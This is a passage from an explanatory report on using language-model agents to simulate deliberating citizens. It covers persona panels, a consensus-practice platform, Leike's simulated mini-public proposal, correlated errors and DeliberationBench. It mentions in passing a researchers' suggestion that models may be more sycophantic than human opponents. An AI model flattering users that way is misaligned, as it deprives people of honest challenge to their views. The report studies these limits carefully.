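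Ashkinaze and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether such panels help a model write for a particular audience. In the first, ten simulated conservatives described what they would personally want from a solar-panel company, and a moderator agent turned their answers into a 50-word product idea. Twenty real conservatives compared 15 ideas produced this way with ones GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt, and chose the panel's idea 88% of the time. In earlier trials, single prompts had produced heavily political ideas, such as a company founded by a veteran, whereas the simulated conservatives mostly asked for practical features.

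In the other two experiments, three simulated liberals criticized a draft by Claude Sonnet, and the model then revised it. Real liberals preferred the revised version in 69% of comparisons on charter schools and 66% on homeless shelters.

This only required the panels to raise some concerns that real members of the audience share, not to reproduce how common each opinion is among conservatives or liberals. The experiments also don't show that the personas were accurate. The panel's versions benefited from extra ideas or criticism, and criticism from agents without personas might have helped as much. Ashkinaze and colleagues say that how accurate a persona must be depends on its purpose, and that replacing people would require very high accuracy.

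### Practice in finding consensus

*Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which users write a policy and try to win support for it. An AI interviewer spoke with 90 Americans about their lives, the minimum wage and whether companies should hire domestic workers before foreign ones. GPT-4.1 reads each interview and predicts how much that person would support the user's policy, from 0 to 100%. The user can click on an interviewee's avatar to hear 60 to 90 seconds of the person's recorded voice, then revise the policy and see how the predictions change. The avatars don't debate one another.

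In a trial with 44 university students, one group could see the predicted support for their policies and open the profiles, while the control group could see only the predicted support. Students with the profiles rated their understanding of other people's views higher (5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.72), and their policies acknowledged other perspectives more often (0.59, compared with 0.31, on a 0-to-1 scale). Both groups reached about the same predicted support, 70–75%. The trial was small and didn't test whether the students became better at discussing policy with people.

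The agents here have to react to changes in a policy as the interviewees would. Ravi and colleagues compared the predictions with the interviewees' votes on two initial proposals and found them 82% accurate. But the students get feedback on their revised policies, which the interviewees never voted on. One student added a subsidy for small businesses and found that the model "acted like it never existed". Others found that vaguer wording could raise their scores. Vaguer wording may also win over real voters, but a student could just be learning what works on GPT-4.1.

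The recordings don't fully protect against this error. The model selects clips that support its own prediction, so if it wrongly predicts that a restaurant owner opposes a policy, the user will hear the owner's real voice giving reasons that seem to confirm the prediction.

### Society's values in AI decisions

The most ambitious proposal comes from Jan Leike, who worked on AI alignment at OpenAI at the time. His blog post *A proposal for importing society's values* (Leike, 2023) considers questions such as how a chatbot should respond when someone asks about abortion. Companies mostly settle these questions themselves. A mini-public, a small group of citizens chosen to deliberate on behalf of the public, could settle them with more legitimacy, but Leike estimates that a reasonably representative one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. AI systems raise far too many such questions to convene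 a mini-public for each.

He therefore suggests recording real people as they deliberate on a sample of value questions, with AI assistants to help them understand the facts. Each participant also writes a page or two about their upbringing, politics and moral convictions. Developers train a model to imitate the participants based on these descriptions, then have copies of the model deliberate on new questions. The copies reach a decision through a voting rule or a negotiated compromise. In one example, a user who objects to a ChatGPT answer presses a button, and a simulated mini-public debates whether the answer was appropriate. If it sides with the user, people can review the case.

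This proposal needs more from its agents than the others do, because they have to represent a population, learn about unfamiliar questions and change their minds as people would. Leike lists three problems: the technical difficulty of getting agents to change their minds as people would, the risk of stereotypes and the lack of anyone to hold responsible for a bad decision. He considers agreement with the decisions of real mini-publics the most relevant of his suggested measures of success, but also the most expensive. Jang and colleagues and Wali and Tayyab simulated real deliberative polls, and their simulations would have failed that test.

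Leike also suggests rerunning a deliberation with different participants to see whether the decision is robust. This check can mislead if the agents share a strong default. On most questions, Jang and colleagues' GPT-6 Sol agents reached similar results whether they all began on one side or all on the other. Those results would look robust by Leike's check, but they were stable because of the model, not because people with different views would agree.

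### Agreement among agents that share a model

If 95 of 100 simulated citizens end up supporting a proposal, that is much weaker evidence of public support than the same result from 100 randomly chosen people. The simulated citizens all run on one model, so whatever makes one of them too favorable probably affects the others too.

The *effective sample size* measures how much this matters. If N agents have equally large errors and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of r, the agents carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

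effective sample size = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

If N agents' errors have a pairwise correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent agents is n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r). With 100 agents and a correlation of 0.5, n is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 100 / 50.5, or about 2. If each agent's error has variance σ², the average of n independent agents has an error variance of σ²/n, and the average of N correlated agents has an error variance of (σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)r). Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula.

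| Correlation between errors | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |

If the correlation between agents' errors is r, the effective sample size can't exceed 1/r, however many agents there are. For illustration, an r of 0.5 would cap it at 2. None of the cited studies reports this correlation for simulated deliberators, but researchers could estimate it by asking the agents many questions with known human answers and measuring how strongly their errors correlate.

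Ignoring the correlation between agents' errors makes results look far too precise. If each agent's estimate of public support is typically off by 10 percentage points, the average of 100 independent agents has a margin of error of about 2 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the margin is about 14 points. Repeating the simulation doesn't reveal the larger margin, because every run uses the same model and will produce a similar answer.

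Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about majority votes, also depends on independence. Suppose voters choose between two options, one of them correct, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right. A majority of 101 voters will be right about 98% of the time. If the voters are copies that always give the same answer, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, like a single voter. The theorem also requires voters to be right more often than not. If each has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 101 independent voters will be right just 2% of the time.

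Human deliberators aren't fully independent either, since they read the same newspapers and influence one another. But they start with different experiences, which a shared model can only imitate. Using several models may not solve this lack of independence, as the Shin-Kori debates showed.

### Defaults as considered judgment

So far, this report has treated a shift toward the default as an error because people answer differently. But a deliberative poll is meant to find out what people would think with more information and time, which may differ from what they think now. A model has learned from more arguments than anyone could hear in a weekend, and agents in debates sometimes converge on accurate views. Its default could therefore be closer to the public's considered judgment than the public's current opinions are. If so, a persona that shifts toward the default would represent a citizen's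 current views poorly but could still be a reasonable prediction of their views after reflection.

The best evidence for this argument is indirect. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether conversations with models change people's opinions in the way deliberative polls do. It used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, covering 12 topics that ranged from taxes and energy to how chatbots should behave. The 4,088 American participants rated proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and rated the proposals again. Three-quarters were assigned to discuss their topic and the rest to talk about travel.

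According to the supplement to *DeliberationBench*, the only system instruction for the policy conversations was not to disclose the model's name or developer. The study therefore tested how models influence people by default, without instructions to persuade. The conversations lasted about 10 minutes, and participants sent an average of 6.6 messages.

About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved an average of 0.94 points in either direction on the America in One Room proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals. Across proposals, the average changes correlated with those in the earlier polls (p = 0.02 and p = 0.01 for the two sets). The correlation was not significant among people who had talked about travel, so discussing policy seems to have mattered. The six models had similar effects.

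One result differed from the polls, where deliberation had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by an average of 0.31 points across all the proposals. Talking to a model left the gap almost unchanged (+0.03). The overall spread of opinions fell by 0.13 points in the polls but grew by about 0.1 points after the conversations with a model, although this growth wasn't significantly different from that in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that models may be more sycophantic than human opponents, which would reduce the pressure on people to reconsider.

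The study's scope also limits how widely its results apply. All participants were American, more than half of the proposals concerned chatbots, and the researchers left out issues such as immigration on which the relevant facts had changed since the polls.

### From similar changes to replacing people

The correlation is good evidence that ordinary conversations with models can influence people in some of the same ways as deliberation. It doesn't show that people would end up at a model's default view after deliberating, because Hewitt and colleagues measured changes in people's opinions, not the models' own positions. Suppose the public rates a proposal 4 before deliberation and 5 after it, and talking to a model moves people from 4 to 4.6. Both changes are in the same direction, but the model's default rating could still be 8.

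Even a perfect correlation doesn't guarantee that support shifts in the right direction on each question. If deliberation moves support for three proposals by +0.2, +0.6 and +1.0, and conversations with a model move it by −0.4, 0 and +0.4, the correlation is perfect, but the model moved people the wrong way on the first proposal and not at all on the second.

Averages can also hide which group changed its views. Suppose that Democrats and Republicans are equally numerous and rate a proposal 7 and 3. If real deliberation moves only the Republicans, to 4, the average rises by 0.5 and the gap between the parties shrinks from 4 points to 3. If a model simulating that deliberation moves only the Democrats, to 8, the average also rises by 0.5, but the gap grows to 5. A government that looked only at the average would not notice that the simulation moved the parties further apart when deliberation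 brought them closer together.

Default views also vary too much to serve as the public's considered judgment. They change with the model, the language and the wording of the question, and when they conflict, at most one can match what a given public would conclude.

A model might estimate the cost of a nuclear reactor and the risk of an accident more accurately than any citizen, but whether that risk is worth taking also depends on how people weigh cheaper electricity against the safety of those who live nearby. Two people can accept the same estimates and still vote differently. The jury theorem applies only if there is a correct answer for the majority to find.

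Leike proposes that AI assistants research the facts while people supply the values, to keep the two kinds of question separate. He acknowledges that the separation is imperfect, because people's values tend to change as they learn more and think more critically. A better-informed simulated citizen may therefore have different values from the original, and a researcher would have to ask some real people to find out whether their values would have changed in the same way.

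Even a perfect forecast of the outcome would not serve every purpose of deliberation. Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that people benefit from taking part, while a model does not. Hewitt and colleagues base their case for deliberative polls on the process, in which people change their minds mainly for reasons they accept. A model that reproduced the result would not give anyone those reasons. Hewitt and colleagues also warn against training models to match the polls, because very different kinds of influence can produce similar changes of opinion.

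### What each use requires

The same shift toward the default does different damage in different uses, so each use needs its own check.

| Use | What the agents must get right | What a shift toward the default damages | A check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a public's verdict | How many people hold each view after deliberation | The forecast, and any estimate of its precision | Forecasts made before a real deliberative poll |
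| Representing an absent person | That person's objections and acceptable compromises | The person's influence on the result | The person's own responses to the same drafts |
| Surfacing arguments | The range of relevant concerns | Coverage of concerns that are far from the default | Arguments collected separately from real members of the group |
| Training discussion skills | Realistic reactions to what the user proposes | The lesson, if users learn to please the model | The user's results with real people |

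A forecast of a public's verdict should be more accurate than surveying people once and assuming that nothing will change. In the Shin-Kori poll, this simple method would have predicted 57% support for resuming construction, about 2 points below the final figure. The closest of the six simulations missed by 10 points. The simple method would be less accurate on an issue where deliberation changes many minds, so the comparison should cover several polls. The final survey also needs neutral wording. Flechtner's prompt told agents to "update" their ratings based on the discussion, which an agent could take as an instruction to change them.

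An agent standing in for an absent person is best tested on drafts the person would have objected to, because an agent that approves every draft will seem accurate if most people approve of most drafts. Researchers could have some participants attend while their agents respond to the same drafts in private, then count how many of the participants' objections the agents missed. Participants should also judge the final statements themselves, as Jarrett and colleagues recommend for future work.

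Simulated deliberators are safest to use for finding arguments, because users can check an argument without relying on the persona that made it. If a simulated tenant points out that a proposed shelter has no bus service, the user can look at a timetable. But if eight of ten agents mention buses, that is weak evidence of how many real tenants care about them. Missing arguments are harder to notice than bad ones, because the output doesn't show what was left out. A user could interview a few real tenants before running the panel and see how many of their concerns the agents raise.

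Practicing with an unrealistic simulated partner can still teach someone to listen or to explain a proposal clearly, but the user may also learn habits that work only on the model. Ravi and colleagues could check for this by asking their 90 interviewees to vote on the students' final policies. If a policy with 75% predicted support won only 50% of the real votes, the student who wrote it would have learned to persuade GPT-4.1 better than the people the model was meant to represent.
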